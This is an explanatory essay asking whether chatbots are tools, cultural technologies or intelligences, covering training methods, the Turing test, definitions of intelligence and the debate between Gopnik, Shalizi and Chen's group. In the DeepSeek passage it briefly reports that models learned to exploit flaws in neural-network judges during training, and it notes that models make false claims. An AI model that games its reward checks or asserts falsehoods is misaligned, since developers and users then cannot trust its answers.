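# Is conversational AI a tool or a form of intelligence, and can it be compared with a young child?

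## What is a conversational AI, and what do "tool" and "intelligence" mean?

A conversational AI, or chatbot, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each is built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Some researchers see these programs as a technology for reusing what people have written, like print and libraries, while others see them as the first machines with general intelligence. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what words mean, and it is hard to separate the two without knowing how a chatbot is made.

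### How developers make a chatbot

A neural network is a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, with numbers called weights that set how strongly each unit affects those in the next layer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network calculates a probability for every token that might come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". To use invented figures, a trained model might give "right" a probability of 60 per cent, "around" 25, "back" 10 and everything else 5. The program picks one word at random in those proportions, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation for the next word. A long reply takes hundreds of these random picks, so the same question can get different answers.

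The probabilities come from pretraining. The network starts with random weights, so its first guesses are useless. At each point in a training text, the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word and scores the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. For the model above, the error is about 0.51 if the next word was "right" and about 2.30 if it was "back". The procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

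Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* describes the program as doing something like counting how often each word has followed a given phrase on the web, but using text that matches the phrase in meaning rather than letter for letter. A literal search would find nothing for most long phrases, because they are new.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward goes to answers that human raters prefer. Much of the assistant persona, meaning the chatbot's helpful manner and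 apparent views, comes from post-training.

People can prefer a wrong answer, however. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers therefore use a program to check the model's answers and base the reward on the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on one of its models, describes this method. A fixed rule decides whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct, and a compiler helps to test the answer to a programming problem. The developers did not use a second neural network to judge reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit the flaws of such judges. During this training, the model's responses grew longer as it came to solve problems with more written working.

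*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents checkable rewards as an improvement on human feedback because they need no human raters. These rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, not on whether it resembles human writing, so a model can earn the full reward for reasoning that no person would have written. The model starts this training with habits learned from human text, but "it predicts what a person would write next" only partly describes the finished chatbot, even though it accurately describes the base model.

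The last step is ordinary software around the model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and filters. An agentic system adds a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. When a user asks Codex to fix a bug, the surrounding program sends the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model produces text, as always, but that text may be a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may then issue commands to read one of the files, change it, run the tests and change it again if they fail. The loop can run for hundreds of rounds, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of a command.

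As of December 2026, the strongest models running in such loops often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They still sometimes make false claims and fail at some things that people find easy.

### Turing's substitute question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. He argued that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle the question, which he found absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would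 go wrong as often as before. In a later passage, a man plays the woman's part. The familiar version, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine, is a simplification.

Because the exchange is typed, the interrogator cannot judge by looks or voice, and may ask about any subject. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The printed answer to the sum is wrong by a hundred, perhaps on purpose, since Turing remarks elsewhere that speed and accuracy in arithmetic would distinguish a machine from a man. He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

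Turing saw that a machine might think quite differently from a person and so lose the imitation game. He conceded that this was a strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine plays well. Failing the game therefore proves little. Passing is supposed to be strong evidence of intelligence, but the philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes this in a discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. His example is a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass, but nobody would call it intelligent, and the credit would go to whoever filled it in. Maudlin grants that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, and a language model doesn't work this way, because its weights could list only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations. But the example shows that the quality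 of a system's answers is separate from how it produces them, and the game tests only the answers.

Models have since passed versions of Turing's imitation game, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4.5's success in 2025 barely made the news. If passing does not settle whether machines can think, we still need the definitions Turing hoped to avoid.

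### Tool, agent, intelligence, understanding, consciousness

A tool is something whose purposes come from its users and makers. An agent is a system that chooses actions for their effects and would choose differently if the effects were different. A thermostat doesn't meet the second condition. If someone rewires the heating so that "on" cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on as the room gets colder, whereas a person would soon stop.

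Intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including new ones. Understanding is harder to define, but a working definition is grasping what words or situations are about well enough to work out what follows from them, including in cases that have not arisen. Consciousness is having experiences, such as pain or seeing the color red, that feel like something to whoever has them.

Answering a question about one of these does not settle the others. A mouse very probably feels pain, though it can solve few kinds of problems. Hardly anyone thinks a chess program enjoys winning, even though it beats every human player. In a *Nature* commentary quoted by Daily Nous, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues illustrate intelligence without independent goals with the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but speaking only when consulted. Will Conner, a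 reader of the site, objected that general intelligence may well require forming new goals when circumstances change, and that the commentary had hardly argued otherwise. The disagreement is partly about how much the word "intelligence" should cover. Using separate words lets us ask how well a system solves problems and, independently, where its goals come from.

Agency can also be defined more strictly or more loosely. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which takes living things as its model, says that a modestly skilled system that maintains itself may be more of an agent, in the biological sense, than a high-performing machine whose task was set by others. By the looser definition above, Codex is an agent to some degree, because a failed test changes what it does next, although its task still comes from the user.

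### Two rival definitions of intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' many definitions have in common. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is a weighted sum over all environments μ that a computer could in principle simulate:

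Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. This weighting favours agents that prefer simple explanations when several fit what they have seen. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula helps clarify the idea, but only approximations of it could be used as a test.

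Legg and Hutter apply their measure of universal intelligence to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue earns a very high reward in chess, but chess carries little weight in the measure, and its reward is low in every other environment. Its universal intelligence is therefore very low, below that of a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

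In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, did not count achievement, however broad, as intelligence. He argued that developers can produce any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that the resulting system may be unable to handle tasks even slightly outside its training. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill counts for more when it is harder to generalize from the practice to the new cases.

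This explains why playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn. A program's strength may reflect only the intelligence of the people who built it. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people downgrade each ability once a machine acquires it, so they can keep seeing humans as special. In Chollet's more charitable account, inferring intelligence from skill was valid for humans but never for machines.

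The table applies both definitions to four cases. Only the chess program's placement under the first definition comes from Legg and Hutter. The other placements are informal because nobody can calculate the scores.

| | Breadth of goals achieved (Legg and Hutter) | Efficiency in acquiring skills (Chollet) |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Very low: handles one kind of problem | None: learns nothing |
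| Chess program such as Deep Blue | Very low: superb at chess, useless elsewhere | Close to none: its skill came from engineers |
| Toddler | Moderate: copes with rooms, objects and people, but with few adult tasks | High: picks up words and games from little practice |
| Chatbot | High for tasks in text and software, low for physical ones | Disputed: very broad skill, after an enormous amount of training text |

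By the first definition, the chatbot ranks well above the toddler on tasks that can be done on a screen, but the second may reverse the order. The second also makes it unclear what to assess, because in Chollet's scheme the intelligent system is whatever does the learning, and a trained network with fixed weights is its product. Most of a chatbot's learning happens before anyone uses it, although a model can pick up a made-up word or an unfamiliar rule from examples within a conversation. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) sensibly points out that a system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency at acquiring skill during that time but may still have some intelligence.

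Everyday speech supports both definitions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that people tend to call a child gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing a lot. But someone who needs a diagnosis wants a doctor who can already make one. Legg and Hutter asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult and found that the answer depends on how much time the child gets to learn the task. They also value quick adaptation, so the two definitions differ less than the table suggests, mainly in whether a system's head start counts against it.

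Each definition has a characteristic weakness, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Definitions by performance can be so loose that existing systems easily meet them. Chollet's can be too narrow because in practice it relies on his own set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. A score on that set may show little more than skill at such puzzles.

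### Why a tool can be intelligent

Something can be both a tool and intelligent, because "tool" describes where its purposes come from and "intelligence" describes what it can do. A farmer uses a sheepdog for the farmer's own ends, and the dog has to be intelligent to be useful. OpenAI has described its product in both ways. *How should AI systems behave*, an older OpenAI post, gives the aim of post-training as "producing a safe and useful tool". The company's charter, as quoted in Scientific American, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could outperform humans at most work and still be a tool in every respect, unless "highly autonomous" means that it sets its own purposes and not just that it works unsupervised.

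Evidence against calling a chatbot a tool would therefore have to show that it has purposes its users and makers did not give it. A higher score on a mathematics test does not show this. By the same reasoning, knowing that a chatbot gets nearly everything from human writing does not settle how well it handles a problem nobody has written about.

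## Why do some researchers call language models a cultural technology?

Nearly everything a chatbot can do comes from human writing, and some researchers think this settles what kind of thing it is. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that language models belong in the same category as writing, libraries and markets, and that it is a mistake to see them as developing minds.

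A cultural technology lets people use what other people have learned. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, remarks that every technology passes from person to person, and he keeps the term for those that change how the passing on happens, as writing and sound recording did. A social technology, such as a market, coordinates people by condensing what they know and want. The four authors think language models are both, and they argue roughly as follows:

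1. Language models summarise and recombine what people have recorded.
2. Libraries, markets and bureaucracies do this too, and none of them is a mind.
3. Agents, such as people and other animals, perceive a changing world and act on it, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals.
4. Language models do not do these things.
5. Giving the same designs more data and computing power will therefore not turn them into agents.

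Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial agent is possible in principle, since human brains achieve agency, but they think existing systems, including robots, are still very far from it.

### Stone soup and the price of coffee

Gopnik explains the view with the folk tale of stone soup. Travellers claim that they can make soup from stones alone. Villagers add carrots, onions and chicken, and the soup turns out rich. The stones correspond to the learning algorithm. The other ingredients are the text that millions of people wrote, plus the work of those who label data, refine prompts and rate answers. Gopnik prefers this tale to the legend of the golem, which she thinks shapes most public talk about AI. In that legend, someone brings a clay figure to life and then cannot control it. She made the comparison in *The Golem vs. Stone Soup* (2024), a talk at a machine-learning conference,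 and used the stone soup tale again at a 2026 event in Los Angeles that the John Templeton Foundation supported and wrote up.

The tale explains where the ingredients come from but not much about how they are combined. To explain that, Farrell and colleagues turn to the price mechanism, as the economist Friedrich Hayek described it. Suppose frost ruins much of Brazil's coffee crop. The price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Oslo who has heard nothing about the frost starts buying less. The price is all she needs to know about events on thousands of farms. It is also lossy, meaning that it leaves out details that nobody can recover from it. A dock strike or a new fashion for coffee could have caused the same rise.

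A summary can do harm by leaving things out. Prices, for example, don't reflect the damage from carbon emissions unless a government taxes the emissions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

Farrell and Shalizi took the comparison further in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call such summaries coarse-grainings, and one of their examples is the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago. The city could have a national grain market only if buyers could trust a few broad grades without inspecting each load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with poorer grain until the blend just qualified for a better grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking scheme cheated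 them.

On this account, a language model is a coarse-graining of its training text. Shalizi describes the central operation as smoothing: the model treats some differently worded contexts as alike and predicts similar continuations for them. Smoothing lets it respond sensibly to prompts that appear nowhere in the training text, but it also makes the model ignore some distinctions. Because training rewards good predictions on average, the model gives up accuracy in rare cases to gain it in common ones. If a government agency uses a model to digest thousands of public comments, for example, the model will probably group the familiar complaints well. It is more likely to miss the single comment, possibly the one most worth reading, that reports a problem nobody had thought of.

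Some researchers who call language models a cultural technology also see using a chatbot as a way of dealing with other people at a distance. In their view, a person who asks for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training text, and with the people who rated the model's answers. Someone who asks for a piece of code is dealing with programmers who once answered questions on the website Stack Overflow. Researchers with access to the model and its training data can partly measure this using influence functions, which estimate how much an output would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. Farrell and Shalizi say users have the illusion of talking only to a machine, when they are also in a relationship with an assembly of people.

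This account describes well where a chatbot's abilities come from, but it is less clear how much it explains about minds. The comparison with markets proves that a system can process information on a vast scale and give people useful guidance without having a mind. Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quotes the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who thought of business organisations and markets alike as "vast distributed computers". Useful answers alone therefore don't prove that a chatbot has a mind, or that it lacks one. Nor does relying on lossy summaries settle the question, because on Farrell and Shalizi's account every organism does so. Macaques, for example, use signals of submission to keep track of who would beat whom, which saves them from remembering every encounter.

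A trained language model also differs from a market in that it keeps working without the people whose writing it learned from. Buyers and sellers do the thinking in a market, and there would be no prices if they all stopped trading. When a coding assistant runs for hundreds of rounds without human intervention, any problem-solving during that time must happen in the model and the software around it.

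### What an agent would have to do

Shalizi is the bluntest in denying that language models are agents. He writes that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one. In his view, telling a model to act as an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He compares language models to paper card catalogues, which also put readers in touch with other people's minds, and finds the fear of uncontrollable AI about as sensible as a nightmare about card catalogues going feral.

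Unlike a card catalogue, a language model in an agentic system can run a test, read the result and change its next step. Whether that amounts to having goals needs a longer discussion, but it is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that these systems do not act. The *Science* article contrasts large models with "more agentive systems", but by 2026 a large model could be part of such a system.

At the Los Angeles event, Gopnik said she would revise her view if a system could "explore the actual external world autonomously itself and change what it thought" as a result. She said such a system would be closer to the autonomous intelligence of a two-year-old. This is a fair test, and more definite than critics of AI usually offer. A child exploring a kitchen would pass every part of it. A coding assistant passes a small part, since it finds new information about a set of files. But it explores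 to finish a task that a user set, and what it finds usually doesn't change the model's weights. It is also unclear whether software counts as part of the actual external world under this test.

Farrell and colleagues' claim about scaling covers only increasing the data and computing power used with current designs. Developers have done that, but they have also rewarded models for correct answers and put them in loops where they can act. The claim could therefore be entirely true and still have little bearing on the systems that companies now build. Farrell wrote *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* five months after the *Science* article. In it, he granted that the models had improved "on various metrics" but kept to the thesis.

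### Does predicting text rule out a grasp of truth?

Farrell and colleagues say that models hallucinate, or make things up, because they have "no conception of truth and falsity" and simply sample text. A related, sound argument is that a model gets its best average error score in pretraining when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true.

In an invented example, the words "Seen from the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" continue with "visible" in 30 per cent of texts and "invisible" in the other 70 per cent. A model that gives "visible" a probability of 30 per cent has an average error of about 0.61. A model that gives it only 5 per cent is closer to the truth, but its average error is about 0.93, so training would push it back towards repeating the myth that the wall is visible.

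Pretraining therefore does not reward a model for saying what is true, but the model may still be able to tell. Real contexts contain clues about who is writing, and "invisible" will appear far more often in a textbook on space travel than in a chain email. A model that kept track of what is true and who tends to get it wrong could predict both kinds of text better than one that tracked neither. Finding out whether any model does this requires studying its inner workings, not just its training objective.

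In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik told the economist Tyler Cowen that models still hallucinate because their objective is to produce what people will like, whereas even a baby's learning aims at truth. That is a reasonable account of post-training on human ratings, although some philosophers think even those ratings pass on a standard of truth, since raters give false answers lower scores. It is not an accurate account of post-training on checked answers, the method DeepSeek described in January 2025, in which a pleasing but wrong solution to a mathematical problem gets no reward.

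Even so, rewarding a model for correct answers does not prove that it understands what truth is, since a pocket calculator gives correct sums without any concept of truth.

Cowen cited performance as evidence, saying that hallucination rates were falling fast and that GPT-5 Pro would beat a very good lawyer on a typical query. Gopnik replied by asking, "Who knows more, you or the UC Berkeley library?" A written legal code contains more law than any lawyer remembers, she said, and nobody calls it a lawyer. Her argument is strong against exam scores, which largely test recall, but weaker against the typical query, because someone has to find the relevant rule in the legal code and apply it to the client's situation. In Cowen's example, the chatbot does that work.

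### Imitation, innovation and new proofs

The thesis rests on Gopnik's distinction between the human abilities of imitation, which is learning from what others already know, and innovation, which is discovering something new about the world. Culture needs both, because, as Farrell and colleagues write, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." Gopnik thinks that four-year-olds are remarkably good at innovation, that adults are worse and that large models are terrible at it. Some of her evidence comes from experiments in which children and models choose unusual tools or figure out how a toy machine works.

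Cowen objected that the *Science* article had left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and could by then prove some theorems. Gopnik answered that these models work like all the others. She said the web contains the steps people took to solve mathematical problems, and a model can find the statistical pattern in those steps and reproduce it elsewhere. She compared such a model to a child in a multiplication class who has learned the formula.

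Training on checked answers adds more than this suggests. Suppose a model writes a thousand attempts at a problem and ten pass the check. Training then makes attempts like those ten more likely. The model has learned something new, because nobody had written down which attempts would pass. After many rounds, its habits can differ greatly from those of the people it first learned from. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote to his post that developers need not match the distribution of the training text, and he calls the possibilities of departing from it "huge". His favourite example is a hobbyist who trained an image model almost entirely on its own earlier pictures until it could illustrate an imaginary world.

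A defender of the cultural technology view can reply that people still wrote the starting text, set the problems and built the checking programs. That is true, but teachers also supply a mathematics student's textbooks and marking, and learning from a culture does not make everything the student does afterwards an imitation of it.

The contrast between imitation and innovation is hardest to maintain in mathematics. In the interview, Gopnik asked whether a model would ever produce a new insight in economics rather than use existing methods. Cowen said he could make up an economics problem nobody had seen and the model would beat most human economists at it. Gopnik remained sceptical and said we would have to see.

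Since then, models have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Are the solutions innovation or recombination? Every proof, including Euclid's, combines accepted axioms, earlier theorems and valid steps. If that makes it recombination, the word doesn't distinguish people from machines. If recombination means staying close to what others have already done, then models did more than recombine when they solved problems that had defeated specialists for decades. I can't see a sense in which models only recombine and mathematicians do something else, unless the word refers to how they find a proof rather than to the proof itself.

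A new theorem is compatible with the thesis. Shalizi notes that markets, bureaucracies and scientific disciplines achieve things that no single human mind could. He wrote in 2025 that if large models can do so too, he had no idea what those achievements might be, and added "Maybe we'll find out." The *Science* article also suggests that models might reveal patterns in human knowledge "invisible to any particular human".

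Shalizi also tells a story that casts doubt on treating a proof as evidence of a mind. In January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written a theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, but their computer had not arrived. They copied the program's parts onto index cards and gave them to graduate students and Simon's wife and three children, the youngest aged nine. Each person followed the instructions on a card when called on, and together they proved theorems.

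If, as this defence implies, a cultural technology can settle questions that no person could, then calling something a cultural technology implies no limit on what it can do. In a March talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) still concluded that generative AI is not "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence". The mathematical results of the following months make the "problem-solving" part of that denial hard to defend.

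### A name that nobody had used before

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) make a careful criticism, concerning meaning, of earlier statements of Gopnik's view, which they call bibliotechnism. They first defend it against the obvious objection that a language model writes new sentences, while a library or photocopier only reproduces text.

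Lederman and Mahowald think a language model's novel text can get its meaning from people, much as the output of simpler machines does. If a photocopier accidentally copies a page from a biography, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because a chain of causes leads back to an author who meant him. New sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way. If a program swaps the names in sentences at random, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had ever written it, but it makes sense because its words and structure come from sentences people wrote.

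They then describe a harder case, in which they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them. The model described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plainly stands for Robespierre, but presumably no human text had used it for him, so it cannot have inherited its reference from the training text.

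Perhaps the reference comes from some other person involved. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The raters.** Models that have had no training on human ratings could probably do the same thing.
- **The makers.** A team might build an identical model for another purpose, and it would be odd if its text then meant nothing.
- **The user.** The same prompt could reach the model by chance, with nobody intending anything by it.
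- **The reader.** Readers could also find a meaning in marks that the wind had made in sand.

They think the most promising answer for Gopnik's side is to appeal to the reader, but they find it simpler to suppose that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. On one philosophical theory, a system has intentions if supposing so explains its behaviour well. Anyone who finds that theory at all plausible should treat this case as some evidence that the model has intentions. They stress that none of this means human-level intelligence is near.

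Shalizi's remarks on prompting suggest the reply that human writing is full of riddles and pseudonyms, and that a model asked for one continues the pattern. That may well be how the model produces an invented name, but it doesn't explain what makes this particular name refer to Robespierre.

### Can a cultural technology be intelligent?

The definition of a cultural technology does not rule out intelligence, and neither does being a tool. To separate the two ideas, Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect. Intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with that individual. Intellect is intelligence that a community has stored in habits, symbols and chains of reasoning. The alphabet, for example, took successive acts of intelligence to invent, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks language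 models offer access to intellect, or at least to the part of it that is online.

The distinction between intelligence and intellect is useful, but people's intelligence depends partly on intellect. A physicist without algebra would solve very few problems. In *A more interesting upside of AI*, a sympathetic essay, the literary scholar Underwood repeats the computer scientist Christopher Manning's observation that humans are not vastly more intelligent than bonobos, and that language gave us so much more power. Underwood doubts that there is any absolutely general intelligence and does not regard culture as a poor substitute for it. He points out that writing began as an echo of speech and later made possible the novel, the index and the scientific paper.

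Evans, one of the four *Science* authors, has since taken this social view of thinking in a different direction. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion is "already here", partly in the "society of thought debating inside every reasoning model". If intelligence was always partly social, the fact that a model is made from many people's work is no reason to deny that it is intelligent.

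Gopnik would not accept this, because she means something else by the word. She told Cowen that general intelligence is a lay idea, and that psychologists find a set of different abilities in children, some of which conflict with each other. In her view, a kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent because it explores the world for itself. She added that a new kitten probably won't change the world much, but a new cultural technology such as print changes it radically.

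## What is the case that language models are intelligent?

People judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do, without examining each other's brains. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature*, applies the same practice to language models and concludes that they already have general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen works in both linguistics and computer science. Their commentary drew letters to *Nature* and long arguments on philosophy blogs, and results from the following months gave both sides more evidence.

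### Judging a machine as we judge a person

The commentary relies on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Suppose a new student solves unfamiliar problems in physics, writes a good essay on Rome and finds a mistake in the textbook. We would conclude that the student has general ability, because that explains all three, while luck or a good memory might explain only one. Models now do such things in more subjects than any one person can. Chen and colleagues argue that if we refuse to draw the same conclusion about models, we are holding them to a higher standard than people.

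Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", and they use clear cases, such as human beings, to establish what is sufficient. The AI critic Eryk Salvaggio quotes the definition in full in a reply, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. A pocket calculator has depth in one domain and no breadth. No person is always right or masters every field, so Chen and colleagues don't require either of a machine.

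In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

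In February 2026 they argued that the best models had reached the first two levels. They did not require the third, because hardly any human would reach it.

The evidence for the first level is good, but it may not be evidence of intelligence. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then pick the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73 per cent of games when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, but in only 36 per cent when it was given no such character. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent. In fifteen-minute games, they chose GPT-5 with the slangy character in 59 per cent.

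Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Ignorance was one of the better signs that a player was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures how humanlike a player seems, and a model that has to hide what it knows to win is hardly showing its intelligence. The case that language models are intelligent therefore depends mostly on the expert level.

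### Bodies, world models and a definition that moves

Critics say that language models lack features that general intelligence requires. Chen and colleagues reply that many of these features are human traits that are not required for intelligence. They grant that even coding agents usually act only when a user starts a task, but deny that intelligence requires setting one's own goals. They also argue that slow learning doesn't rule out intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

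On their account, a system has a world model if it can correctly say how things would turn out under other conditions. A chatbot asked what would happen if a glass fell on a pillow instead of a stone floor will answer that the glass would probably survive. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people didn't think him less intelligent for it.

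In the discussion on Daily Nous, Will Conner called the comparison with Hawking unfair because Hawking had a human body and pursued his own aims all his life. Conner added that people who think intelligence needs a body are usually concerned with feedback, meaning that an intelligent system has to act, see what happens and adapt. This is a better objection than the one the commentary answers, but it applies less to models that run programs and read the error messages than to models that only chat.

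Another reader, Daniel Story, found something "shifty" in the commentary's use of the word "intelligence". The commentary first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Later, when critics mention tasks that involve movement, it calls this anthropocentric bias, even though its own definition made human tasks the standard. Story concludes that the alien on the radio might be intelligent and still lack general intelligence as first defined. The blog post *Turing cycles* points out a second slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a phrase that makes people think of superintelligence and film robots.

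Chen and colleagues could repair the argument by dropping the first definition and keeping the one about breadth and depth. They also have a decent reason to leave out movement, since paralysis does not make a person less intelligent. But the repaired claim, that models match people across a wide range of tasks that can be done in text, is smaller than their title suggests, and someone still has to decide how wide that range must be.

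### A table with every answer

Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table that contains a reply to every possible conversation. The table is a problem for any argument that infers intelligence from behaviour, and calculating its size shows what kind of problem it is.

Suppose there are 50,000 possible tokens and the table has to cover every exchange of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. There are 50,000 choices for the first token, 50,000 for the second, and so on:

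50,000^100 ≈ (10^4.7)^100 = 10^470

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if the table left out gibberish and only ten tokens made sense at each point, it would still need 10^100 entries, or a hundred billion billion for every atom. Real conversations often run to thousands of tokens, which would require a far larger table.

No real system can be such a table. A chatbot may have memorised famous passages and old exam questions, which is a good reason to test it on new questions, but it can't have stored a reply to every prompt. It can handle prompts nobody has written before only by using patterns that hold across many cases. In practice, then, a chatbot doesn't just retrieve stored replies. Finding out what those patterns are requires looking inside the models.

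Maudlin says size is "beside the point" because his argument is conceptual. If something without intelligence could give all the right answers, then being intelligent cannot be the same thing as giving the right answers. Similarly, defining a square as a figure with four equal sides would be wrong even if nobody had ever drawn a rhombus, because a rhombus has four equal sides too.

The mere possibility of Maudlin's table is therefore enough to refute a definition, but not an inference. Footprints in the snow could come from a boot on a stick, but we still infer that somebody walked past unless we have reason to suspect a trick. Most of the commentary is inference, and the arithmetic supports it by ruling out one rival explanation. But the reply about world models relies on a definition, on which having one requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were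 different. The objection succeeds here because Maudlin's table would answer all of those questions and so would have a world model by that definition.

Maudlin then cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system need not be larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute.

### Does it matter where the answers come from?

Maudlin also has an argument that doesn't depend on the table. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery was grown, but a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that many people had been making convincing imitations. Similarly, he says, it matters that a clever answer came from someone with a human brain and no phone, because we know that kind of system can think. We don't yet know this about a computer program built by a large team of engineers, so wanting more evidence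 is not a bias. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with thought, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

Salvaggio goes further, arguing that it is circular to treat these systems' language as evidence of thought, because engineers built them to produce language that seems thoughtful.

They are right that origins matter, but how much they matter depends on how easily a system could produce the behaviour without the ability. A model trained on a vast number of sentences about grief will produce a moving one whether or not it understands them, so the sentence is weak evidence of understanding. A working program is better evidence because it can be tested by running it. Salvaggio more or less accepts this, writing that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. *Peirce's revenge on the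 Chinese Room* also limits the objection. It grants that behaviour may be weaker evidence in AI than in animals, which share our biology, but finds this most persuasive as a reason not to infer consciousness from behaviour alone.

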